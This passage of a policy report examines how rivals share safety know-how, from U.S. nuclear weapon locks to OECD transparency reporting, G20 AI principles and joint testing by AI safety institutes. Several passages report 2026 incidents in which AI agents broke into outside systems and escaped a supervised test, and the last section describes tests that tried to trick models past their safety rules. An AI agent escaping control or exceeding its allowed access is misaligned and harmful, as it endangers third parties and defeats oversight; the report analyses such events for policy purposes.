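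The United States shared nuclear safety methods with some countries and not others. To find out why, Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compared four cases using archives and interviews with senior people. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at the supplier's motives. A supplier might hold back because helping a new nuclear power could look like approval of its weapons and encourage others to build their own. A government that feels safer with its weapons might also handle them more aggressively, which Stafford and colleagues describe as risk compensation. Ding agrees that motives matter, but argues that the technology itself also affects whether sharing is feasible.

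| Recipient | Period | Type of technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared it |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared it |

A simple device can be explained at a distance, even to an enemy. For example, an American official could tell a Soviet one that every weapon should have a switch that blocks its firing circuit until someone enters a code, that no one person should know the whole code, and that the weapon should disable itself after several wrong attempts. Soviet engineers could build their own version from that description without either side learning anything about the size, materials or explosive power of the other's warheads. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, even discussed the new locks in a public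 speech.

Complex devices are much harder to share this way. Later locks were deep inside the warhead, so a thief would have to take the weapon apart to get around them. An American engineer helping a foreign colleague install one would need to know the layout of the foreign warhead, and might reveal the American layout by explaining where to put the lock. A very detailed explanation could also teach the colleague how to defeat the lock on a stolen American weapon.

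Much of the necessary skill, such as knowing which tests catch a bad design, is also tacit. Ding argues that scientists can pass on this skill without giving away secrets only if they have worked together enough to trust each other. They need to know which questions are off limits and to believe that the other side isn't using the meeting to spy.

American and Russian weapons scientists had a working relationship by the mid-1990s. The directors of their laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and the scientists soon ran joint physics experiments that had little to do with weapon safety. In 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange information on keeping warheads safe and secure. The cooperation that Ding studied continued until 2007.

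The United States and China did cooperate on other nuclear matters. Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes work on nuclear science, power and civil safety that followed the political opening of the early 1970s. But in 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and contact between the two countries' weapons laboratories became politically toxic. The United States and Pakistan also distrusted each other. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared an American lock might contain a secret switch that would let the United States disable their weapons.

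Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but so do other explanations. In the 1990s Russia was short of money and hardly a rival, and the United States badly wanted to prevent the theft of Russian weapons. The United States had less reason to help Pakistan, which had just tested its first bombs against American wishes. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of trust, complexity and political will.

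The cases also can't show whether sharing prevented an accident. No country is known to have had an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, including China and Pakistan, which didn't get the complex devices. Soviet engineers might also have invented their own locks without a hint from Washington. Ding's study is more useful for understanding when rivals can share safety methods than for estimating how much sharing them helps.

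Ding's argument weakens the case for limiting talks between rivals to harmless subjects. If the trust needed for complex safety work comes from technical work, years of talks about incident reporting may not produce it. RAND, which prefers non-technical talks with China on AI, also cites the same locks as evidence that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

Contacts between experts are also easier to lose than to build. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese specialists from 2014 to 2020, partly on protecting nuclear material from terrorists. China and the United States also opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Competition between the two governments has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to NTI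 (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. NTI helped host an unofficial meeting of experts at the centre in July 2026 to keep the discussion going.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

A country that imports reactor fuel has to stay on good terms with its supplier, and a laboratory that uses a foreign AI model over the internet is in much the same position. Sharing a model's weights is more like supplying a reactor with a lifetime's fuel, because the recipient can keep running the model after relations break down. The nuclear evidence therefore favours sharing access over sharing weights if the supplier wants to keep some influence.

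Fuhrmann's finding about training also applies fairly well to AI. Scientists who learn to run a peaceful reactor gain skills that remain useful for weapons, and engineers who learn to train a medical AI model can use much of the same knowledge to train one for hacking. An AI forum that offers other governments advanced technical courses might spread more lasting capability than one that gives them an old model. Courses on interpreting test results carry much less of this risk.

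Simple AI safety methods can also be explained from a distance. For example, a developer can advise a rival to make its agents ask a human before using a password they have found, and the rival can follow that advice without seeing the developer's model. Teaching testers how to draw out a model's full hacking ability is harder to do from a distance, like teaching someone to install a lock deep inside a warhead, because it takes practice and may reveal how the teacher's own model works. This comparison doesn't show which of these methods the United States and China could actually exchange.

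Large AI projects are also easier to monitor than most software, because they need advanced chips that few companies can make and data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could plausibly count chips roughly as they now count fuel rods. But a count would only show a country's computing capacity, and the same chips can run a harmless chatbot or train a dangerous model.

### Where the comparison fails

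Uranium is scarce, heavy and countable, so inspectors may notice if a country diverts some of it. Model weights can be copied perfectly while the original stays in place, so inspectors counting them would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Safeguards based on counting would therefore work much better for chips than for models.

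The nuclear bargain also relied on a fairly clear physical difference between reactor uranium and weapons uranium. Most power reactors use uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent, so inspectors can measure how close a country's uranium is to weapons grade. Suppliers still couldn't agree to ban sales of enrichment equipment. AI has no comparable measurement, since the same model may help a bank find flaws in its software and a criminal exploit them.

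Nuclear locks were also unusually easy to separate from weapons capability. They don't make a bomb more powerful, though they may make a government more willing to move its weapons around. By contrast, a developer that shares a dual-use AI technique, such as training on human feedback, may also give away a commercial advantage.

AI may also spread faster than nuclear technology. A country needs years to build a reactor and train the people who run it, so suppliers have time to notice and respond if its intentions change. Governments took more than sixteen years to get from Eisenhower's speech to a treaty in force. Open-weight AI models may match the best closed ones within months, so a forum that moved that slowly would be setting rules for models anyone could already download.

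Finally, governments owned the nuclear secrets they shared, so an American president could decide to tell Moscow about a lock for nuclear weapons. Private companies build most advanced AI and hold most of the knowledge about making it safe. A government that promises to share safety methods may not have them, and a company can release a model to the whole world without asking any forum. Private companies also run many nuclear power stations, but they need a government licence and must let inspectors in. An AI version of the nuclear bargain would need similar legal power over developers, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

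## What has the OECD's sharing of AI practices achieved?

The OECD collects information that governments and companies volunteer, organizes it so that people can compare it, and publishes it. It can't make companies accept inspections. Little of the information could help anyone build a dangerous model, so critics mostly doubt that the work changes anything.

The OECD's main tools are a set of principles, a database of national policies, a monitor of AI incidents and a scheme in which companies report how they manage risk. The reporting scheme matters most for safe development because its information comes from the companies that build advanced AI.

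### Principles, policies and incidents

The AI Principles of 2019 contain five principles for people who build and use AI and five recommendations for governments. One principle is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, and one recommendation is that governments should invest in AI research. Member governments revised the text in 2024, partly because of generative AI such as ChatGPT. The revision adds that people should be able to safely override, repair or shut down a system if it risks causing undue harm.

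Few developers would disagree with that, but it doesn't address the difficult part, which is detecting a break-in. A developer can shut down an agent that has broken into a website only if it notices, and OpenAI took eight weeks to notice the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal.

The OECD's AI Principles have had a clearer effect on the wording of laws. The OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system in 2023, and the EU's AI Act uses a very similar one. The G20 also drew its own principles from the OECD's. A common definition makes it easier for companies that sell in several countries to tell which laws cover their products. Nobody has linked it to the prevention of an accident.

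Since 2020 the OECD has run an online database of national AI policies, which now lists more than 1,000. A ministry drafting rules on AI in hiring can look up what other countries have tried. Most of these policies are already public, so the database mainly saves officials time. According to the OECD, ministers' priorities at their February 2026 meeting included wider tracking of policies and live data on computing capacity and investment. The computing data could be more useful for safety, since it would give governments a rough idea of who can train a frontier model.

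The incident monitor, which began in 2023, uses software to find news stories about harm from AI and sort them by type. Because it relies on news stories, it can't warn governments about anything journalists haven't already found, which is why its entry on the 2026 break-ins left out Google. It is better suited to spotting trends, such as a rise in voice-cloning fraud, although a higher count may only mean that newspapers are covering the subject more.

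The OECD's vocabulary for incidents may prove more useful than the monitor. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Singapore's proposed reporting pilot would need a similar distinction to cover near misses, and its members could adopt the OECD's instead of negotiating their own.

### The Global Partnership on AI

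Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 to give governments practical advice from outside experts. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start. Expert groups worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation.

The partnership's experts mostly wrote reports. They advised governments on using AI against climate change and studied data trusts, which are bodies that manage data on behalf of the people it describes. In 2023 some of the experts proposed requiring companies to release a reliable detection tool with any powerful model that generates text or images. The EU's AI Act now requires companies to make AI-generated content detectable. This rule may be the partnership's most important contribution to policy, but many other people were also asking for it.

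In July 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work. The combined body kept the GPAI name and had 44 members, including countries outside the OECD such as India, Brazil and Singapore. The merger ended some duplication and let the non-OECD countries take part as equals in AI discussions that OECD members had dominated. China is not a member of the OECD or GPAI.

### What companies report

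The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process lists 11 actions for developers. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies followed it. The OECD tried out a questionnaire in 2024 and launched it in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough outside review so far.

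| Section | Example of what the OECD asks |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Does the company use incident reports from other organisations? |
| Managing risks and security | How does it limit access to unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency | Does it publish the results of its safety tests? |
| Governance and incidents | How does it tell others about incidents and misuse? |
| Identifying AI content | How do users know that they are dealing with AI? |
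| Safety research | What does it invest in research on safety and bias? |
| Human and global interests | How does it support the UN's development goals? |

OECD staff check very little of what companies report. They confirm that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They don't assess whether the answers are true, though the company has to attest that they are, to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can remove a company from its list of participants for giving false information or acting against its own report, but someone outside the OECD would probably have to discover the problem first.

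### Reading OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains a few details that a rival laboratory could use. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make it misbehave. They had access to early versions for several months. A smaller developer could use those figures to judge whether its own testing is too limited, and could learn the names of some independent testing organisations that OpenAI uses, such as METR and Apollo.

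A regulator could treat the report as a list of promises to check. OpenAI says that only staff who need the weights of unreleased models for their work can access them, that a dedicated team watches for insider threats, and that an independent auditor reviews its security at least once a year. A regulator could demand the latest audit if it had the legal power to do so, but otherwise it would have to rely on OpenAI's own account.

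The answers about incidents are much less informative. The OECD asked only for a yes or no on whether the company uses incident reports from other organisations, and both OpenAI and Anthropic answered yes. Anthropic did use one in July 2026, when OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in led it to search its own records. But the form gave no way to predict this, because a company that never reads other companies' reports could also answer yes. OpenAI said that it shares information about its own incidents "when appropriate".

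OpenAI's answer about secure testing looks incomplete in hindsight. The company said it tests unreleased models in environments with restricted access, logs and monitoring. Those measures help stop people from stealing or leaking a model. The answer doesn't mention stopping an agent from getting out of them, the failure that occurred fifteen months later.

Most of the useful details in OpenAI's report were already public in documents it had published with its models, but the report put them under headings that other companies also use. It contained almost nothing about how to build a stronger model. The OECD tells companies to leave out confidential material, and OpenAI described its training data only in general terms to protect trade secrets.

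Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much less detailed. Most of its answers only direct the reader to the company's website. One of its few specific additions is that Anthropic has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. That agreement probably matters more for safety than the report does, because it lets companies share details that none of them would publish.

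### What readers can compare

The OECD wanted readers to be able to compare companies. Suppose two developers both report that they attack their own models before release to find weaknesses. One may have hired 100 testers for several months, while the other had two engineers spend an afternoon on it. Unless both give figures, readers can't compare their testing.

Bogen and colleagues studied the first 24 reports and found few error rates or test scores. Most companies didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can later change or delete.

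Bogen and colleagues also suggest that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail than they could because they prefer to send readers to their own documents. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the review, and one of the review's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The criticism is more convincing because it doesn't flatter those donors.

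In September 2025 the OECD published its own analysis, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which examined reports from 20 organisations. The OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes larger technology firms as more advanced in assessing risks to society as a whole. Organisations that develop highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some of the larger ones were trying out technical labels such as watermarks, which are hidden signals in AI-generated content.

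These findings are useful as a rough picture of the industry, especially for a government that has never dealt with a frontier developer, but less useful for judging a particular company. For example, the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that all of the first 19 participants said they used several layers of protection against AI risks, so that question can't identify the careless participants.

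### Who takes part

When the OECD launched the scheme, thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, pledged to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). All thirteen reported that year, although Amazon was six months late. By the end of 2025 there were 25 reports, which Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called a modest result for a project backed by the G7's large economies. One of the 25 came from a South Korean preparatory school rather than an AI company, and three others came from organisations with fewer than ten employees.

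The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. It is simpler and is meant to attract smaller firms. Model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI now answer different sets of questions. More of the questions have fixed answers, and some deal with AI agents. The OECD estimates that it takes about three to four hours to complete. Fixed answers should make companies easier to compare, but they may also reveal less, as happened with the yes-or-no question about incident reports.

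OECD (2026) encouraged the organisations that had pledged to use the new version to report by 1 September. About 20 of the more than 50 organisations had published a report by 19 November. Others reported without having pledged, so there were already more reports for 2026 than for 2025. The figures below come from counting the reports on the OECD website.

| | 2025 | 2026, up to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
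| All reports | 25 | 35 |
| From Japan | 9 | 8 |
| From the United States | 7 | 7 |
| From France | 0 | 10 |
| From other countries | 9 | 10 |

The growth came almost entirely from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Japan, which had started the process, supplied the most reports in the first year. Companies seem to join when their own government promotes the scheme, so participation could fall when the presidency passes to another country. Only 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again, counting Google.

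Several important developers were missing. Amazon, SoftBank and France's Mistral AI had pledged to use the new version but hadn't yet published a report. Neither Meta, whose model also broke into another company's systems in 2026, nor Elon Musk's xAI has published one in either year.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba couldn't take part in the first round, because the OECD accepted reports only from organisations based in its member countries, GPAI members or countries that endorse the AI Principles. Bogen and colleagues found that the same rule excluded companies from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

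### Has reporting changed what companies do?

The main evidence of an effect concerns how companies organise themselves. Several participants told the OECD that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical staff, lawyers and executives. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also cites these benefits. They are plausible, because somebody has to ask the security team who can copy the model weights and ask the lawyers who reports an incident. These questions can reveal gaps where nobody knows the answer.

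But neither the OECD's summary nor Bogen and colleagues' review names a company that changed a test, a safeguard or a release because of its report. In their published questionnaire, Bogen and colleagues asked companies whether completing the form had encouraged internal changes, but they didn't say how many answered yes. They received 110 replies to the whole survey, mostly from people they reached through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels. About half of the respondents knew of the scheme but not in detail.

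Companies may also have been describing changes that they made for other reasons. The news service MLex noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) that the reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI. A company that improved its testing to comply with the EU's AI Act would have done so without the OECD's questionnaire.

The 2026 break-ins are a further reason for doubt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published reports in 2025, and their models still broke into outside systems. This isn't a failure of the scheme, since an annual questionnaire isn't designed to carry urgent warnings, but it does show that reporting is far from enough to prevent accidents.

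### The argument over voluntary reports

The OECD's director for science and technology, Jerry Sheehan, argued that voluntary reporting can spread good practice and make national rules less fragmented, according to the New Telegraph, a Nigerian newspaper. A company operating in ten countries would rather answer one set of questions than ten, and it could put the staff time it saves into safety work. Amanda Craig of Microsoft made a similar point about streamlining. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce, which sells business software, argued that openness can also win customers.

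Companies also hope to influence later rules. When the Canadian software company OpenText (2026) joined, its chief executive said that taking part would ensure the framework "reflects the realities" of using AI agents in large businesses. Governments can benefit from such experience, but they should expect companies to recommend rules that serve their own interests.

Critics reply that companies decide what to reveal. Speakers at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 said that voluntary commitments were producing patchy results and that governments might need legislation to understand the risks (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Still, standard questions were better than each company choosing its own, and a future law could reuse them. Journalists, customers and courts can also use a company's published answers as evidence against it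 if it turns out to have misled them.

The two sides disagree most about whether to rank the reports. Participants told the OECD that scoring them would penalize honest companies and discourage others from joining. They have a point, since a company that discloses its incidents would look worse than one that hides a larger number. But if readers can't tell good practice from bad, careful companies gain no advantage from reporting, and customers have little reason to read the reports.

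Independent audits would weaken the case against ranking, because a company could no longer improve its score by keeping quiet. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report outsiders have audited, who audited them and what they found. They also suggest that governments could favour companies with meaningful reports when awarding contracts. That would give Meta and others a reason to join, but without audits it would also reward companies for writing well about safeguards they may not have.

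## What has the G20 achieved on AI?

The OECD and the network of AI safety institutes both leave out China. The G20 includes China, Russia, India and the United States, and its members produce about 85 per cent of the world's economic output, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). If they agreed on a way to warn each other about dangerous AI, the agreement would cover nearly every country able to train a frontier model. So far they have agreed only on principles and on sharing experience of using AI.

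### A forum without a staff

The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The presidency passes to a different country each year, which chairs the meetings, proposes the agenda and drafts the texts. Officials known as sherpas, who personally represent the leaders, negotiate the wording for months. Joint texts require the consent of every participating member and are not binding.

The agenda can therefore change sharply from one year to the next. The United States took over from South Africa on 1 December 2025 and chose lighter regulation, energy supplies and new technology as its themes, according to Martí Noticias, a US government-funded news service for Cuba. Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed the South African presidency as a year of "radical agendas" about climate change, diversity and aid. A G20 project continues only if the next country to hold the presidency wants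 it, whereas the OECD has staff who can keep a database running for years.

### From Osaka to Chapel Hill

G20 leaders first dealt with AI indirectly in 2018, when they discussed how new technology would change work. The following year in Osaka, they endorsed the G20 AI Principles, which they took from the OECD. The principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, accountability, and "robustness, security and safety".

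Later presidencies mostly collected examples of how governments put the principles into practice. The leaders received a set of national policies in Riyadh in 2020, and a second set, on helping small firms adopt AI, in Rome in 2021. In New Delhi in 2023 they promised to cooperate on international AI governance, share information on ways of using AI, and take a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, so that last theme predates the current American presidency.

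On 2 September 2026, ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on a joint statement and the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. China and Russia supported both. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 has 21 members, counting the European Union and the African Union. Washington had announced that it wouldn't invite South Africa to any meeting that year, so South Africa was almost certainly the member missing from Lutnick's count.

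### What the ministers agreed

The G20 ministers published *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which is a general statement, and the AI Prosperity Objectives, a list of nine goals for G20 work on skills.

| Subject | What the ministers agreed | Possible effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Fund basic research, link laboratories with business, share results from abandoned projects | Small; the texts contain no plan for safety research |
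| Standards | Favour voluntary standards led by industry, advance "measurement science for AI" | Better measurement could improve evaluations |
| Skills | Expand training, apprenticeships and AI education in schools | Indirect |
| Security | Promote "secure and trustworthy" AI, test new technology in supervised settings | Unclear, because the ministers didn't define "secure" |
| Exchange | Share good practice on skills and adoption voluntarily, protect trade secrets | Small; nothing on sharing incident reports |

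The research clause on abandoned projects is the most interesting for knowledge sharing. Scientists rarely publish failures, so other teams waste time repeating them. A laboratory that spent a year on a failed safeguard could save others that year by reporting it. But the clause also covers failed attempts to make models more powerful, and the ministers didn't distinguish between the two. The only limits they set were laws on privacy, security, data protection and intellectual property. They also didn't say whether governments should share these results with other countries.

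The ministers came closest to mentioning the testing of advanced models with the phrase "measurement science." Both words also appear in the new name of the network of AI safety institutes. A member could cite the phrase to justify joint work on evaluations, although the ministers neither set a task nor named anyone to do the work.

Another clause asks governments to consider faster approval for pilot projects, because "supervised environments carry lower risk". That is reasonable for a drone flying over an empty field but less so for AI agents, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a supervised test in July, less than two months before the meeting.

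The ministers also wrote that, through free competition, consumers would decide which AI models best met their needs. Consumers can judge whether a chatbot answers well, but they have little way of knowing whether it might attack someone else. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had chosen the agents that broke into their systems.

### What they left out

The three texts contain nothing specific about frontier risks. The ministers didn't mention models that help people make weapons, agents that escape their developers' control, testing before release, the security of model weights or incident reports. They did acknowledge the G20 AI Principles, so the principles' 2019 language on safety still applies.

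The omission is clearer beside the section on supply chains, where the ministers wanted members to exchange data on global production capacity to monitor disruptions in real time. They were evidently willing in principle to share warnings, at least about shortages. A similar arrangement for AI would let one government tell the others that a type of agent had started breaking into websites.

Early news reports also described a clause that the published principles don't contain. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report, said the principles called for governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on the first day of the meeting that a White House official had said Washington would press for this. The published principles instead ask governments to use existing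 rules where possible and to limit new ones to gaps. The Czech technology site smartmania.cz's *Evropa reguluje předem, Amerika u soudu. Výsledek je podle Bruselu skoro stejný* noted that the text wasn't yet public, which may explain the mistake. It is also possible that other members had the clause removed.

### Did members keep their New Delhi promise?

The G20 doesn't check whether its members keep their promises, but the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto does. The group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) scored members on nine of the commitments leaders made in New Delhi, including one to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI".

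Each member could get one of three scores for its actions between September 2023 and October 2024:

- +1 if it promoted international cooperation on AI and also furthered discussions on governance
- 0 if it only promoted cooperation
- −1 if it did neither

The group averages the members' scores and converts the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent, 0 becomes 50 and +1 becomes 100. All twenty members scored +1, so the G20 got 100 per cent. The group didn't score the African Union, which joined at that summit.

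This is weak evidence that the promise achieved anything. The leaders promised to cooperate and hold discussions, so a government could comply by attending meetings. Under the group's guidelines, even a verbal affirmation could count, and the action didn't have to be new. Argentina got credit for, among other things, co-organising a seminar on web accessibility and AI, and for a UN resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus. No country opposed that resolution, so it can't show which governments were trying harder.

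The scores also don't show what members would have done without the promise. Britain was already preparing its AI Safety Summit of November 2023 before the leaders met in New Delhi. The group publishes its evidence so that readers can judge the scoring, but a test that every member passes can't distinguish a useful forum from a useless one. A more informative promise would name an action and a deadline, such as telling other members about a serious AI incident within ten days.

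### Light rules or close coordination?

American officials argue that light rules bring useful technology to people sooner. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States wanted "more growth and innovation around the world". Lutnick said the statement would give entrepreneurs confidence to invest, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

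The Carolina Principles support this argument by asking regulators to count the harm caused by delay. Suppose a hospital tool would prevent 200 deaths a year. A six-month review would lead to about 100 deaths that the tool would have prevented. If the review might find a fault that would otherwise kill 300 people, it is worth doing only if the chance of such a fault is above one in three. Regulators who ignore the 100 deaths will review too much. But for a frontier model, nobody can estimate the chance or size of a disaster nearly as well as the benefits of an early release. A regulator who counts only the effects that are easy to estimate will probably approve models too quickly. The principles also mention "other factors" but don't name any.

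Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the meeting that governments should regulate actual harm and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone. By September 2026 this advice allowed much regulation of AI agents, because agents had by then broken into real organisations. Two other executives, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, raised the need for international standards and oversight, according to the Greek technology site Infocom.

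Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, rejected the idea that innovation and regulation are opposites. In an AFP interview carried by Boursorama, *Régulation de la tech* (2026), she cited a survey in which 80 per cent of Europeans thought strict rules for AI were important for safety. If people trust regulated technology more, they may also adopt it faster.

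She added that the two systems differ less than people think, because Europe sets rules in advance and America often reaches similar results through lawsuits. Meta's settlement with American states in August partly supports her view. The company will pay at least $12.1 billion and limit teenagers' time on its platforms, though no federal law requires it to.

Lawsuits work best when victims know who harmed them and survive to claim damages. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in twelve weeks after it happened, and only because OpenAI reported it. After a major AI disaster, compensation would come too late. Europe's approach also has weaknesses. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and its unit for assessing the most advanced models had only 36 staff in the summer, according to smartmania.cz.

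Virkkunen also wanted governments to coordinate closely on new threats, including attacks by rogue AI models. The Carolina Principles allow such coordination but don't arrange it. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she told Bloomberg.

### Can a forum spread weak rules?

The G20's texts contain no technical knowledge, so they don't spread dangerous capabilities. The G20 could still hinder safety by persuading governments that new AI rules are unnecessary.

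A non-binding text can influence laws, as the OECD's definition of an AI system did. A ministry writing its country's first AI law could borrow the Carolina Principles in the same way, and officials who oppose a new safety agency could quote them. The principles might matter most in countries with few AI specialists, where a ready-made G20 position saves work.

Washington could also use the principles in trade disputes. The ministers agreed to address "unnecessary market access barriers", and an American negotiator could argue that a safety test is one. Washington has already used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease digital rules that large American technology companies dislike.

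A country that copied the G20 principles would get a milder policy than Washington's own, which in June included a block on foreign access to two Anthropic models. Foreign governments that read only the G20 text wouldn't learn that the United States, while promoting light rules, had found it necessary to hold back its strongest models.

The effect is probably not large. The ministers called on members to develop their own policies. Their rule about gaps can even support new regulation, since few existing laws cover an AI agent that escapes from a test. Despite the text, other leaders called for mandatory testing that month, and the White House demanded immediate disclosure of incidents in October. Three months is too short to tell whether the principles will shape laws that ministries are still drafting.

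The larger problem may be the missed opportunity. Ministers from the United States, China, Russia and Europe rarely discuss AI in one room, and they spent this meeting on adoption, skills and trade. The United States and China announced their own incident channel later in September, so incidents weren't too sensitive a subject for those two.

### Who is in the room

The host's power over invitations also limits the G20. The United States excluded South Africa, a full member, from every meeting in 2026. Among other complaints, Rubio accused its government of revealing confidential information. Whether or not he was right, members who suspect each other of leaking are unlikely to share details of an unfixed security flaw.

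The G20 is more divided on wider politics. Foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October, and the meeting ended without a joint statement, according to EconoTimes' *G20 Ministers End Atlanta Talks Without Consensus on Several Security Issues* (2026). The United States published its own summary instead. Rubio said that with countries at war taking part, "it's very difficult to agree on a common line" (The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*). The Americans cancelled the group photograph after European officials refused to stand beside Russia's foreign minister, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега's *САЩ не поканиха Украйна на Г-20*.

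Ministers from the same governments had agreed on AI two months earlier, probably because the AI text committed them to so little. An agreement to inspect each other's laboratories or report incidents quickly would need far more trust.

As of 4 December 2026, the leaders had not yet met, so they had adopted nothing. They are due to meet on 14 and 15 December at President Trump's golf resort near Miami, where the United States plans to present the Carolina Principles for formal adoption. Russia's G20 envoy, Marat Berdyev, described the draft declaration as advanced but said that members still disagreed about trade (РИА Новости, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026). Negotiators have set aside 11 and 12 December for final talks (Осколкова, *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*, 2026).

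Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. It coordinates the network of AI safety institutes, so it is well placed to put the testing of advanced models on the G20's agenda. One official has named debt and international finance among Britain's likely priorities.

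## What do governments gain by testing AI models and weighing the evidence together?

The network of AI safety institutes does far more technical work than the G20. The network's ten members have published three joint tests since November 2024, and in July 2026 they finished a guide to testing. The experts behind the International AI Safety Report and the scientists on the UN's panel advise governments by reading existing research and judging what it shows, and do no testing themselves.

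The joint tests have taught the institutes more about testing than about the dangers of AI, as intended. A government can't safely rely on another country's result until it knows why two laboratories might score the same model differently.

### Three joint tests

| Published | Who took part | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Britain, Singapore, the US | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, multilingual questions | 14 in the multilingual part |
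| February 2025 | Nine members, with American help on the hacking part | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests, hacking exercises | 10 |
| July 2025 | The same nine members | Four main models, unnamed | Fraud, leaks of private data, hacking exercises | 9 |

In the first test, three teams gave Meta's open-weight Llama model the same school maths problems. Singapore's team recorded 89.9 per cent correct answers and the American team 96.4, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams then exchanged code, read each other's transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different methods to extract the final answer. The scoring program marks a model wrong if it runs out of space while working through a problem, even if it was about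 to get the answer right.

After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. The error rate in its first result was more than two and a half times as high, and a team working alone would have had little reason to doubt that result.

A reading test produced a wider gap, this time because the teams prompted the model differently. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 for Singapore, which gave it four worked examples, and 73.3 for Britain, which gave it none. All three scores are valid, but the American one is closer to the best the model can do, while the British one is probably closer to what an inexperienced user would get.

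For the second test, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts. They asked two open-weight models for help with subjects such as violent crime, money laundering and plagiarism, and tried to trick them into ignoring their safety rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the models.

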